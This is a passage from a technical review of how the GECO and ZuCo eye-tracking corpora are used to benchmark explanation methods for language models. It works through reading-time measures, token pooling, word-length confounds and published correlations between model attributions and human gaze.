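The task affects eye movements in a way that carries over to new people, but the eye-movement classifier's 0.69 should be compared with the 0.65 that BERT's encoding achieved from the words alone. The natural and task-specific sentences evidently differ in content, despite the team's efforts to match their length and difficulty. Eye movements respond to content too, so some of the 0.69 may come from the text. The eye-movement classifier did significantly better than the text alone for only three of the ten new readers. A test restricted to the 63 repeated sentences would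 avoid the difference in content.

Other recordings also suggest that overall speed is only a partial guide to a reader's purpose. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024), where participants read paragraphs, reading time alone identified the reader's goal about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The eye-movement classifiers use totals and averages for a whole sentence, such as how much of it the reader skipped. This limits their relevance to benchmarks of explanations, which usually compare each word's share of the reading time and so leave out overall speed. In the 2021 study, Hollenstein and colleagues also trained a neural network on measurements for each word. On ZuCo 2.0 it reached 65 percent within readers, no better than BERT's encoding of the text, and about 53 percent across readers. The network had many parameters and few examples, so its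 weak result does not rule out that the task changes how readers divide their time among words. But the evidence that people read less when searching is much stronger than the evidence that they divide their time differently.

### GECO and ZuCo side by side

Both ZuCo corpora have missing data, most of it in ZuCo 1.0. According to *Fast and Slow Rhythms of Naturalistic Reading*, two readers lack one of the six blocks of natural reading, and nine further sentences lack eye-tracking data. *Integrating LLM, EEG, and Eye-Tracking Biomarker Analysis for Word-Level Neural State Classification* (2023) reports that in the task-specific data, one reader has no sentences for the "job title" relation, another has none for "wife", and a third has none for "wife" or "political affiliation". Averages for "wife" therefore come from ten readers. Studies handle such gaps differently. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text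 Translation*, for example, dropped three of the 12 readers.

The ZuCo articles compare their reading times with GECO's but don't report how reliable the averages are. If ZuCo's readers agreed with one another as well as GECO's monolinguals did, the reliability of total reading time would be about .89 for 12 readers and .93 for 18, by the Spearman–Brown formula. These estimates are probably too high for task-specific reading, where people stop at different points. The large number of papers on ZuCo doesn't make up for its few readers because, as *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out, reusing the corpora adds no new people.

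GECO is the better corpus for testing whether attributions from a general-purpose model such as BERT resemble ordinary reading, because it has far more text. Researchers can also use it to test whether the match improves when the model receives the preceding paragraphs, or changes when people are reading in a second language. It has no classification labels, so a researcher explaining a sentiment classifier has to train it on other text and cannot check its answers on the novel.

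ZuCo suits questions about models with a specific task. Its 400 review sentences make up 4 percent of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, so a researcher can train a sentiment classifier on the rest and explain its decisions on sentences that people have read. The researcher can also use the treebank's labels to check whether the model was right, and delete words to test whether an attribution is faithful on the same sentences used to compare it with gaze. With the relation sentences, especially the repeated ones, the researcher can test whether giving people the model's task brings their gaze closer to its attributions.

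| | GECO | ZuCo 1.0 | ZuCo 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text type | One detective novel | Film reviews and Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| Context on screen | Up to 145 words of a continuing story | One sentence | One sentence |
| Readers | 14 English monolinguals, 19 Dutch–English bilinguals | 12 native English speakers | 18 native English speakers, plus 10 for the benchmark |
| Size (English) | 54,364 words, about 5,000 sentences | 21,629 words, 1,107 sentences | 15,138 words, 739 sentences |
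| Task | Follow the story | Read reviews with occasional ratings; read for comprehension; find a relation | Read for comprehension; find a relation |
| Languages | English and Dutch | English | English |
| Labels for training a model | None | Sentiment and relations | Relations |
| Brain recordings | None | EEG | EEG |
| Sentences read under both instructions | None | 48 | 63 |
| Known gaps | One author; student readers; some words run together | Missing blocks; the two Wikipedia tasks on different days | Same order for all readers; later cleaning removed two readers |
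| Best suited to asking | Do a general model's attributions resemble ordinary reading in context? | Do a sentiment or relation classifier's attributions resemble reading of the same sentences? | Does the match improve when people have the model's task? |

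## One sentence worked through: from fixations to a score per word and token

An eye tracker produces a list of positions and times, and an attribution is a list of scores for word pieces. To compare them, researchers first have to turn each into one number per word. They make several choices on the way, and different studies choose differently. An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Reader A reads the sentence "The plot is unremarkable throughout" with five fixations:

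1. "plot" for 200 milliseconds
2. "unremarkable" for 250
3. "plot" again for 180, a regression
4. "unremarkable" again for 150
5. "throughout" for 220

Reader A never looks directly at "The" or "is".

### Reading times and regressions

The five reading times in GECO and ZuCo differ in how they count these fixations. Single fixation duration has a value only for words with exactly one fixation. Gaze duration stops when the eyes first leave a word, while total reading time includes later returns. Go-past time, as Cop and colleagues define it, starts with the first fixation on a word and runs until the eyes move to the right of it, so it includes any time spent back on earlier words. For reader A, the results in milliseconds are:

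| Measure | The | plot | is | unremarkable | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | – | 200 | – | 250 | 220 |
| Single fixation duration | – | – | – | – | 220 |
| Gaze duration | – | 200 | – | 250 | 220 |
| Go-past time | – | 200 | – | 580 | 220 |
| Total reading time | – | 380 | – | 400 | 220 |

Reader A looked back from "unremarkable" to "plot" for 180 milliseconds. Total reading time adds these 180 milliseconds to "plot", where the eyes landed. Go-past time adds them to "unremarkable", where the regression started (250 + 180 + 150 = 580 milliseconds). Gaze duration and first fixation duration exclude them, along with the second look at "unremarkable".

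Total reading time and go-past time both divide the same 1,000 milliseconds among the words but rank the words differently. "Plot" ranks above "throughout" by total reading time (380 to 220) and below it by go-past time (200 to 220). Either ranking is defensible, because the recording doesn't show why reader A went back. The extra time should count toward "unremarkable" if that word was hard to fit into the sentence, but toward "plot" if reader A wanted to check what was unremarkable.

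Hollenstein and Beinborn used total reading time, which is also GECO's most reliable measure. They considered first fixation duration for models such as GPT-2, which process text strictly from left to right. Later words cannot help such a model predict earlier ones, so the first words of a sentence would receive disproportionately high scores. Hollenstein and Beinborn still thought that regressions contain valuable information about how people process a sentence.

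Researchers who want to test both views of a regression can use the measures in *EMTeC*, the corpus of people reading machine-generated text. It separates the time spent on a word before the eyes first move past it (400 milliseconds for "unremarkable") from the time spent on earlier words after a regression from it (180 milliseconds). *EMTeC*'s table of measures seems to swap two definitions, describing "incoming regressions" as those that start from a word and "outgoing" ones as those that land on it.

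GECO and *EMTeC* define single fixation duration differently. In GECO it is the duration of a word's "first and only" fixation, which excludes "plot" and "unremarkable" because reader A returned to both. *EMTeC* requires only a single fixation on the first pass, so these words get 200 and 250. Under GECO's definition, the measure has no value for any word that a reader fixated more than once, and these are often the long and rare words that stand out in other measures. This may be why *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (2023) found that a model's attention correlated more weakly with single fixation duration than with the other four measures. The paper's explanation is that the other four include regressions to important words, but two of them, first fixation duration and gaze duration, exclude regressions by their usual definitions.

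### Is a skipped word zero or missing?

The dashes in the table could mean zero, because reader A spent no time on "The", or a missing value, because there was no fixation to measure. The choice affects averages across readers. Suppose reader B is slower, with total reading times of 200 milliseconds for "The", 300 for "plot", 0 for "is", 1,000 for "unremarkable" and 500 for "throughout". The average for "The" is then 100 milliseconds if reader A's skip counts as zero and 200 if it counts as missing.

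If skips count as zeros, a word's average reading time equals the proportion of readers who fixated it multiplied by those readers' average time on it. For "The" this is 0.5 × 200 = 100. If skips are left out, the average is only the time spent by readers who fixated the word, and this can reverse the order of two words. If one reader in ten looks at "of" for 300 milliseconds and all ten look at "film" for 250, "of" scores higher when skips are left out (300 to 250) and much lower when they count as zeros (30 to 250).

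Cop and colleagues left skipped words out of their averages, which is reasonable for a study of how long people spend on the words they look at. Counting skipped words as zero is better for a measure of relative importance, because skipping a word is a sign that it needed little effort. Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues (2021) partly avoided this choice in *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior*. They trained language models to predict eight eye-movement features for each word, including total reading time averaged over all readers and the proportion of readers who fixated the word.

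*EMTeC* codes skipped words as 0 in its files but excludes them from the averages in its article. Averages computed directly from the files will therefore be lower.

A third approach is to discard words with data from too few readers. *Leveraging Human Reading Behavior for Keyphrase Extraction* (2026), which recorded reading through webcams, treats a character's value as invalid if more than half of the participants have no valid data for it. This prevents averages based on only one or two people. If the rule were applied to words and skips counted as missing data, it would remove "is" from the example and keep "The", which one of the two readers fixated. In a large corpus it would remove many articles and prepositions. Hollenstein and Beinborn found that both people and BERT give these words low scores, so a benchmark without them would probably show less agreement.

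Zeros also cause problems for some comparisons. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the gaze of people answering questions about film plots with the attention of models on the same task. Cop and colleagues used the same measure to choose their novel. In one direction, the divergence is infinite if the model gives any weight to a word with a human score of zero, so researchers have to add a small amount to every word's score or compute the divergence in the other direction. A rank correlation doesn't have this problem, although words with equal scores have to share a rank.

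### Averaging two readers

Reader B spent 2,000 milliseconds on the sentence, twice as long as reader A. Hollenstein and Beinborn remove such differences in speed by converting each reader's times into shares before averaging. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, do the same and give the formula. If t(j, r) is reader r's total reading time on word j, and R is the number of readers, the word's human score is

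h(j) = (1/R) Σᵣ [t(j, r) / Σₖ t(k, r)],

where k runs over all the words in the sentence.

Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, reverse the order. They average the times in milliseconds and then divide by the total for the sentence. The two methods give:

| Word | Reader A's share | Reader B's share | Average of the shares | Average time (ms) | Share of the average time |
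|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | .10 | .050 | 100 | .067 |
| plot | .38 | .15 | .265 | 340 | .227 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unremarkable | .40 | .50 | .450 | 700 | .467 |
| throughout | .22 | .25 | .235 | 360 | .240 |

"Plot" ranks above "throughout" if each reader's times are converted to shares before averaging (.265 to .235), and below it if the milliseconds are averaged first (.227 to .240). Averaging milliseconds weights each reader by their total reading time. Reader B has two thirds of the total time, and so two thirds of the weight in the score for "plot": ⅓ × .38 + ⅔ × .15 = .227.

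Speed differences this large are common in real data. Hollenstein and colleagues report that in ZuCo 2.0's relation-search task, the fastest reader averaged 2.32 seconds per sentence and the slowest 8.73. Averaging milliseconds would give the slowest reader, who was also the least accurate, nearly four times as much weight as the fastest.

Computing the shares first gives all readers equal weight, which is usually better when the question is how people divide their time. However, someone who finds the answer after two fixations has crude shares, roughly one half for two words and zero for the rest, and these count as much as the shares from a careful reading with 20 fixations. Researchers can limit this problem by requiring a minimum number of fixations per reader and sentence.

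Shares also depend on sentence length. The average share is .20 in a five-word sentence and .05 in a twenty-word one. This doesn't affect a ρ computed within each sentence, but it would distort one computed over all the words of a corpus. For that kind of analysis, Hollenstein and Beinborn also adjusted the scores for sentence length.

### From word pieces to words

The human data now has one score per word, but the model's scores are usually per token. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and splits any word outside it into smaller pieces. *GazBy* (2022), a search system that uses predictions of gaze, gives the example of "bluetooth", which becomes "blue" and "tooth". Suppose a model splits "unremarkable" into four pieces, and an attribution gives "The" .10, "plot" .25, "is" .05, "throughout" .20, and each piece of "unremarkable" .10.

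Adding up the pieces gives "unremarkable" a score of .40, the highest in the sentence. The model's order is then "unremarkable", "plot", "throughout", "The", "is". This is the same as the human order from averaging shares, so ρ is 1.0.

Taking the largest piece instead gives "unremarkable" a score of .10, which ties it with "The" at rank 3.5. With ties, ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and here it drops to about .56. Averaging the pieces also gives .10, and therefore the same ρ. The table combines these rules with the two ways of averaging the readers.

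| Human scores | Sum of the pieces | Largest piece |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the readers' shares | 1.00 | .56 |
| Share of the average time | .90 | .46 |

The eye movements and the attribution are the same in all four cells. The example is extreme because one word out of five is split into four tokens, whereas most words in ordinary English text are a single token for models like BERT. Averaging over thousands of sentences will also smooth out some of the differences. But the effect may not average to zero, since models mostly split long and rare words, which people also read slowly.

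*GazBy* aligned the two sides in the opposite direction, by giving each piece the gaze value of its whole word. This suited its purpose, which was to train a network to predict a gaze value for every token. It would be a poor way to score an attribution, because the human score of .45 for "unremarkable" would appear four times, each opposite a model score of .10, and ρ over the eight tokens would be only about .12.

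Published comparisons have used all three ways of merging pieces. Morger and colleagues add the scores, and Wu and colleagues add the sizes of the gradients. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) takes the maximum. According to Wu and colleagues, Sood and colleagues also took the maximum, while *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) took the average. The main text of Hollenstein and Beinborn's article does not give a rule for merging pieces.

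Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why Sood and colleagues found little resemblance between a transformer's attention and human gaze, while Bensemann and colleagues found a strong correlation. This is plausible, but Sood and colleagues used the model's last layer and Bensemann and colleagues used the first, so comparing their results doesn't separate the effect of the pooling rule from that of the layer. Isolating the pooling rule's effect would require applying both rules to the same layer of the same model.

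The best rule for combining token scores into a word score depends partly on the attribution method. Attention weights sum to one over the tokens, so the sum over a word's pieces is the attention the whole word receives. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a fixed total among the tokens, so a word's pieces should also be summed. Gradient saliency has no fixed total, and the size of a gradient is never negative, so each additional piece can only increase a word's summed score, even if the model is no more sensitive to that word than to others. Taking the maximum or the average avoids this, but does not account for the possibility that a model relies on several of a word's pieces together.

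Summing can greatly favor words with many pieces. An attribution that gave every token the same score would contain no information about the model, yet after summing, "unremarkable" would have four times the score of any other word, and ρ with the human scores would be .71. A random baseline that shuffles the token scores before merging them would show how much of ρ comes from the number of pieces in each word. Shuffling the word scores would not show this, because it breaks the link between a word's score and its number of pieces.

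Some evidence suggests that the effect is much smaller in real text. Wu and colleagues summed the pieces for seven models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The average correlation with gaze on ZuCo ranged from .04 to .24, depending on the model and task. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the models' gradients vary from token to token, which may hide part of it.

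### Special tokens, punctuation and the ends of sentences

A model's input also contains tokens that nobody reads, such as markers for the start and end of a text. Morger and colleagues discard the scores of these tokens. This can remove a large part of the total attention, because BERT's heads often concentrate on the marker that separates sentences. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing the attention to this marker had little effect on the output. *GazBy* kept the special tokens and assigned them a gaze value of zero, so that its network would learn to ignore them. In a benchmark, these zero values would add easy matches for any attribution that gives the tokens low scores, and would heavily penalise attention-based attributions.

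Punctuation rarely has a reading time of its own. In *EMTeC*, a fixation on a comma or full stop counts towards the preceding word, and one on an opening bracket or quotation mark counts towards the following word. Most models, however, treat punctuation marks as separate tokens. If the invented sentence ended with a full stop and the model gave that full stop a score of .06, adding it to the score for "throughout" would raise that word from .20 to .26, above "plot" at .25. The ρ with the human scores from averaging shares would then fall from 1.0 to .90. Discarding the full stop's score would leave ρ at 1.0, but the human score for "throughout" might still include a few milliseconds of reading time on the full stop. *EMTeC* provides an optional step that removes the model's scores for punctuation.

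Brandl and colleagues leave out the first and last tokens of each sentence because transformers behave unusually at the edges and because the E-Z Reader, a computer model of human eye movements that they used for comparison, does not predict fixations there. Human reading is also unusual at the edges. People may pause at the end of a sentence to put its meaning together, and in experiments they have to press a button to continue. Leaving out two tokens removes a large share of a short sentence. Without "The" and "throughout", the example has only three words left, so ρ can take very few values.

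Some sentences drop out because the words in the eye-tracking files do not line up with the model's tokens. Morger and colleagues processed 4,559 English sentences from GECO and 853 from ZuCo, which is 15 and 19 percent fewer than the 5,373 and 1,053 that Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues had from the same reading tasks. Morger and colleagues nevertheless describe the sentences they excluded for misalignment as a small set. Alignment usually fails on unusual strings such as hyphenated words, numbers and names, so the remaining sentences are probably simpler than the full corpus.

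### Correcting and documenting the data

These calculations assume that the eye tracker assigned each fixation to the right word. The most common error is vertical drift, in which the recorded positions gradually move up or down until a fixation appears on the wrong line. This affects GECO, where whole paragraphs appeared on the screen, and the longer sentences in ZuCo. A word that the reader looked at may then have a total reading time of zero in the files, just like a skipped word.

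Manual correction is more accurate than automatic correction, but slower and subjective. *Combining Automation and Expertise* (Al Madi, Torra and colleagues, 2025) presents Fix8, a free program in which a person makes corrections with the help of automated suggestions. In a test with 14 users, Fix8 was 44 percent faster than manual correction and equally accurate. *Sure About That Line?* (2026) aims to assign fixations to lines automatically in real time, with an estimate of confidence.

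An automatic rule for correcting drift can misplace regressions that a benchmark is meant to include. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a corpus of people reading chatbot responses, applies such a rule when a fixation seems to land to the right of the previous one but on a different line. The rule treats the change of line as drift and moves the fixation to the nearest word on the previous fixation's line. But a real regression from the start of one line to the end of the line above also goes to the right. The rule would move it to the end of the current line, which the reader has not yet reached. The corpus includes the raw recordings, so other researchers can try a different correction.

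The *EMTeC* team corrected vertical drift by hand and released the fixations both before and after correction. They also removed fixations made before people started reading and after they looked away from the text. Such fixations can greatly affect some measures. If reader A had glanced at "throughout" before starting the sentence, all the earlier words would have a gaze duration of zero, because the eyes had already passed them. Total reading time would change only by the length of the glance. The team did not correct horizontal drift, which is harder to see. They expected it to cause few errors because a fixation has to cross a word boundary to count for the wrong word, though this happens more easily with a short word like "is" than with a long one like "unremarkable".

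The minimum fixation length also affects reading times. If reader A's return to "plot" had lasted 90 milliseconds instead of 180, the 100-millisecond minimum of GECO and ZuCo would exclude it, and the total for "plot" would be 200 milliseconds, below the 220 for "throughout". Without the minimum, the total would be 290. The webcam study of keyphrases accepted fixations as short as 16.7 milliseconds, so its reading times are not directly comparable with those of the two corpora.

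Different programs can also place the start and end of a fixation at different times. Some algorithms group nearby gaze points, and others detect saccades by their high speed. Jakobi and colleagues warn that results can differ even between implementations of the same algorithm. They want researchers to publish their settings and the data from all three stages of processing: the raw gaze positions, the fixations and saccades, and the measures for each word.

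*Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) is a good example of current practice. It corrects vertical misalignment by hand, excludes recordings of very poor quality and detects fixations with the public pymovements software. It reports the algorithm, its spatial threshold (one degree of visual angle), the minimum duration (100 milliseconds) and measures of data quality. Both the raw and the cleaned data are published.

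The model's side of the comparison needs the same care. *EMTeC* gives every token an identifier and a link to its word, so researchers can merge the attention scores of a word's tokens by any rule they choose. The team rejected two language models as sources of text partly because the way they handled spaces made it hard to match tokens to words.

GECO and ZuCo have no such links for the models compared with them, so each study has to build its own and should publish them. It should also report its reading-time measure, its treatment of skipped words, the order of averaging, the pooling rule and the number of sentences lost in alignment. Once the scores exist, recomputing ρ with a different pooling rule or averaging order takes little effort. If one attribution matches gaze better than another only when the scores of a word's pieces are summed, the difference may come from how the model splits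 words.

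## The same explanation methods scored on both corpora

Papers that compare attention with gaze often start from a result of Sood and colleagues, who recorded their own eye-tracking data instead of using GECO or ZuCo. Their 23 participants answered multiple-choice questions about film plots of 200 to 250 words. The same questions were answered by LSTMs, which process a text word by word, convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words, and XLNet, a 24-layer transformer from which they took the last layer's attention weights. Hollenstein and Beinborn cite the study as evidence that a transformer's attention "deviates strongly from human fixation patterns".

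The Kullback–Leibler divergence from human gaze was only .003 higher for XLNet's attention than for the LSTMs'. This difference was statistically significant, but the one between XLNet and the convolutional networks was not. XLNet's attention was therefore less like gaze than the LSTMs', but it is hard to say how far from gaze it was, because the three kinds of model were compared only with one another and not with a baseline such as attention spread evenly over the plot.

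Sood and colleagues counted how many of nine trained versions of each model answered correctly for each of the 32 plots, and correlated this count with the divergence between the model's attention and gaze. For the LSTMs the correlation was −.73, so more of them were right on plots where their attention was closer to gaze. For XLNet it was −.16, the study's most quoted number, and not significant, perhaps because the XLNet models got nearly everything right and the count hardly varied. Bensemann and colleagues misread the −.16 as the correlation between XLNet's attention and gaze. When they computed that correlation from the same recordings, they got .43 for one set of plots and .33 for the other.

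### Gradients against last-layer attention

Hollenstein and Beinborn provide better evidence against last-layer attention, scoring both it and gradient saliency on GECO and ZuCo. Token j's saliency is the sum of the gradient scores s(i, j) over every masked token i, so a token ranks high if it affects the predictions of many tokens. The total measures how sensitive BERT is to each word when filling in the whole sentence, and does not explain any single output, such as whether a film review is positive.

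Hollenstein and Beinborn used GECO's monolingual readers and, from ZuCo, the film reviews and the Wikipedia sentences that people read for comprehension. They tested BERT and two lighter versions of it, DistilBERT and ALBERT. The table gives the average ρ with relative fixation duration.

| Attribution and corpus | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, GECO | .54 | .51 | .48 |
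| Saliency, ZuCo | .68 | .64 | .62 |
| Last-layer attention, GECO | .18 | .06 | .26 |
| Last-layer attention, ZuCo | .11 | .03 | .37 |

Saliency scores best for every model on both corpora. Kendall's τ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence gave similar results. Attention scores poorly for every model, but least poorly for ALBERT, probably because ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer. Bensemann and colleagues found that all of ALBERT's layers correlate with gaze about equally well, so its last layer may behave much like its first.

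Scores for single sentences vary widely around these averages. The standard deviation across sentences is about .39 for GECO and .22 for ZuCo, so a GECO sentence one standard deviation below BERT's average has a ρ of only .15. Hollenstein and Beinborn conclude that the small differences between the three models can be neglected. The spread is a poor reason to neglect them, because the averages cover so many sentences that their standard errors are only about .006 for GECO (.39/√4926) and .007 for ZuCo (.22/√924). BERT leads in both corpora, and its lead is probably real, but too small to matter to someone judging whether a single explanation resembles reading.

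### Counting letters

The same article reports how strongly a word's length in letters and its frequency in English correlate with reading time and with BERT's saliency. All figures are averages of within-sentence ρ.

| | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's saliency and reading time | .54 | .68 |
| Word length and reading time | .69 | .75 |
| Word length and BERT's saliency | .65 | .72 |
| Word frequency and reading time | −.36 | −.52 |
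| Word frequency and BERT's saliency | −.48 | −.65 |

On both corpora, word length matches human reading better than BERT's saliency does. An "attribution" that scored each word by its number of letters would come first in this benchmark, although it contains no information about BERT and would give the same scores for any other model, including an untrained one. A high ρ alone therefore doesn't show that an attribution reflects anything about the model.

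Long words take longer to read, and a measure of reading effort should reflect that. This becomes a problem when eye-tracking data serve as a standard for explanations. BERT has no direct access to the letters of a word, but its saliency follows length almost as closely as human reading does. Frequency is one likely reason, since rare words tend to be long and BERT's saliency tracks frequency even more closely than people's reading times do. Studies that add up the scores of a split word's pieces also raise the scores of long words.

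How much agreement is left once length is taken into account? If saliency and reading time had nothing in common except their link to length, their expected correlation would be roughly the product of the two links. This is .69 × .65 = .45 for GECO and .75 × .72 = .54 for ZuCo, compared with observed values of .54 and .68. The partial correlation expresses the remainder on the usual scale:

(r(s,t) − r(s,l) × r(t,l)) / √((1 − r(s,l)²)(1 − r(t,l)²)),

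where s is saliency, t is reading time and l is length. It comes to about .17 for GECO and .31 for ZuCo. These are rough figures, because the formula should be applied to each sentence before averaging, and frequency would probably account for some of what remains. They suggest that BERT's saliency shares something with reading beyond word length, but much less than .54 and .68 imply.

Hollenstein and Beinborn's shuffled baseline doesn't address this problem because shuffling also destroys the link between a word's score and its length. Letter count is a baseline that keeps this link.

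Morger and colleagues found that last-layer attention correlates much more weakly with word length and frequency than human reading does, which may be the main reason its ρ with gaze is low. If so, the benchmark ranks the two attributions largely by how closely they follow length and frequency, which has no clear connection with how well they explain BERT.

Readers and BERT both give low scores to function words like "the", which fits the same pattern because these words are short and common. Interjections such as "Oh" are an exception. They are also short, but they received the highest average score from both readers and BERT. Hollenstein and Beinborn suggest that interjections interrupt the flow of reading. They conclude that saliency may be a "cognitively more plausible" way to interpret language models than attention, but this claim is about resemblance to people, not faithfulness to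 the model.

### Four languages and two more versions of attention

Morger and colleagues repeated the comparison in English, Dutch, German and Russian, and added first-layer attention and attention flow. The English data came from GECO and ZuCo, and the Dutch data from the GECO participants who read the novel in translation. The German data came from 75 people reading passages from biology and physics textbooks, and the Russian data from 103 people reading unconnected sentences. Morger and colleagues tested a separate BERT model for each language and one multilingual BERT on all four.

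With the single-language models, first-layer attention and attention flow correlated with gaze about as well as saliency did, while last-layer attention was again weaker. The earlier advantage of saliency over attention was therefore an advantage over last-layer attention. The best methods reached a ρ of about .8 for German and about .5 for Russian and both versions of GECO. In the multilingual model, first-layer attention and attention flow often scored more than .1 below saliency.

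Word length remained a confound. Length alone correlated with human reading at ρ = .85 in German, where agreement with the models was highest, and at ρ = .61 in Russian, where agreement was low. Morger and colleagues note that the attributions that track length and frequency most closely also tend to match gaze best. They also state that their comparison measures how well a method mimics human behaviour, not how faithfully it represents the model.

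To measure the role of length and frequency, they fitted regressions that predict each word's relative reading time. R² is the proportion of the variation in reading time that such a regression accounts for. Length and frequency together accounted for 14 percent in GECO and 30 percent in ZuCo, which looks low next to correlations of .69 and .75. The regressions with attributions from the English BERT gave a different ranking from ρ:

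| Predictors of relative reading time | R², GECO | R², ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| Length and frequency | .14 | .30 |
| First-layer attention | .60 | .40 |
| Last-layer attention | .59 | .39 |
| Attention flow | .59 | .40 |
| Saliency | .28 | .17 |
| First-layer attention, length and frequency | .72 | .60 |
| Saliency, length and frequency | .39 | .39 |

In the linear regression, saliency scores lowest among the attributions, while last-layer attention, which had the lowest ρ, scores about as well as the best. Scores are also higher on GECO than on ZuCo, reversing the earlier order. Morger and colleagues suggest that saliency's relation to reading time is less linear than attention's, which would lower its score in a linear regression but not in a rank correlation.

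### When sentence length enters the score

Sentence length is a likely reason that last-layer attention does so well. Non-linearity does not explain it. Morger and colleagues computed ρ within each sentence but fitted the regressions to all the words of a corpus at once. Relative reading times and attention weights are both shares of a total, so both are smaller in longer sentences. An attribution that divided attention equally among the words of each sentence would not show which words matter, but it would still predict much of the variation in relative reading time across the corpus. Last-layer attention is often close to even.

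Saliency would gain less from this if Morger and colleagues scaled it by the maximum, as Hollenstein and Beinborn did, rather than by the total. Word length and frequency gain nothing from it, which helps to explain their low R² in GECO. The Russian results also fit this explanation. The Russian sentences have 5 to 13 words, a much narrower range than GECO's, and the R² of first-layer attention is only .10. Adding sentence length to the regression would test the explanation directly.

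Bensemann and colleagues pooled words in a similar way. They compared gaze with attention in 31 variants of 11 transformers on six datasets, including GECO and ZuCo 1.0, without training the models further. They averaged the attention each word received, converted attention and reading time to shares of the sentence total, and computed one ρ over all the words of a dataset. For first-layer attention in the lower-case version of BERT, ρ was .82 on GECO. On ZuCo, it was .69 for the film reviews, .72 for reading for comprehension and .32 for the relation search.

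Short sentences probably also raise these figures. Bensemann and colleagues removed one-word sentences because both shares are always 1, which inflated the correlation, but two- and three-word sentences have a milder form of the same problem. When the researchers divided by the paragraph total instead, many of the correlations became much weaker. They report this to explain their disagreement with Sood and colleagues, but it also suggests that part of the correlation comes from dividing by sentence totals.

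Their comparisons between models are safer, because every model receives the same sentences. The first layer had the highest correlation in 66 percent of cases, and in the rest it was on average only .055 below the best layer. Larger versions of a model did not reliably match gaze better than smaller ones. Training made more difference than size. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained more and on more data, reached .71 on GECO. Most of BERT's successors do better than BERT on language tasks but match gaze less well, so resemblance to human reading is a poor guide to a model's ability.

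### Why ZuCo gives higher scores than GECO

Which corpus gives higher scores depends on the calculation. Within sentences, BERT's saliency scores .14 higher on ZuCo than on GECO. Over all the words of a corpus, first-layer attention scores higher on GECO, both in Morger and colleagues' regressions and in Bensemann and colleagues' correlations. The effect of sentence length may account for this reversal, because GECO has many very short sentences. The gap within sentences needs another explanation, and at about 15 times its standard error, it is too large to be due to chance.

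None of these studies tested the cause experimentally. Hollenstein and Beinborn suggest that the number of sentences and their average length may play a part. Having more sentences makes an average more precise but does not raise or lower it. Sentence length could matter, since ZuCo's sentences average 19.5 words and GECO's 12.7, but its purely statistical effect is small. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a true correlation of .70, the expected ρ is .66 in a 20-word sentence, .64 in a 13-word one and .54 in a three-word one. GECO's very short sentences will lower its average, but probably by only a few hundredths.

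The type of text is a stronger candidate. Morger and colleagues showed that the English GECO results resemble the Dutch GECO results more than the English ZuCo results. The two GECO versions differ in language, readers and BERT model but share a novel, so something about the corpus matters more than the language. Much of Christie's novel is dialogue in short, common words, whereas Wikipedia sentences mix articles and prepositions with long names and technical terms. That mix gives both people and models clearer contrasts to follow. The calculation above supports this explanation. The agreement expected from word length alone is .54 for ZuCo and .45 for GECO, and this difference of .09 would account for about two thirds of the gap.

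A difference in the number of readers explains little, because most ZuCo sentences have about as many readers as GECO's, and the Russian corpus scores only about .5 despite having 103 readers.

The last possible cause is context, since GECO's readers knew the story so far, while the models received one sentence at a time. Hollenstein and Beinborn give the example of two consecutive sentences that mention Sherlock Holmes. The name is easier for the reader the second time, but BERT's input does not include the first mention. This would lower agreement on GECO but not on ZuCo, where people also saw one sentence at a time. The conjecture is reasonable, but Hollenstein and Beinborn did not test it. The Russian readers had no story to remember, and they agreed with the models as little as GECO's readers did, so context is unlikely to be the only cause.

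### Larger models and stricter controls

Most of these studies use the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a model from 2018. Later studies have tested many combinations of model, layer and reading measure, and the review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes the patterns of agreement as diverse. The main change is the move to decoders such as Llama, which process text from left to right and generate it one token at a time.

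The results for BERT have held up on ZuCo, but they do not carry over to Llama. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, compared both models with the Wikipedia sentences of ZuCo 1.0, averaging the correlations over several reading measures. They put instructions like those the readers had received in front of each sentence. For reading for comprehension they found:

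| Attribution | BERT | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | .69 (first layer) | .40 (second layer) |
| Attention flow | .74 | −.11 |
| Gradient saliency | .68 | .27 |

Attention flow fell from first place on BERT to below zero on the decoder. In a decoder, the first tokens collect attention from everything that follows. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected for this, but they think the correction may have diluted the signal. The ranking of the methods on BERT therefore cannot be used to predict their ranking on a decoder. The comparison does not isolate the cause, since the two models differ in architecture, training task and size. *OASST-ETC Dataset* points to architecture more than size. On chatbot responses, the encoders BERT and RoBERTa matched gaze better than the decoders Llama and Mistral, and the number of parameters made little difference. This held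 even though the comparison used each model's best layer, which gives models with more layers more chances of a good match.

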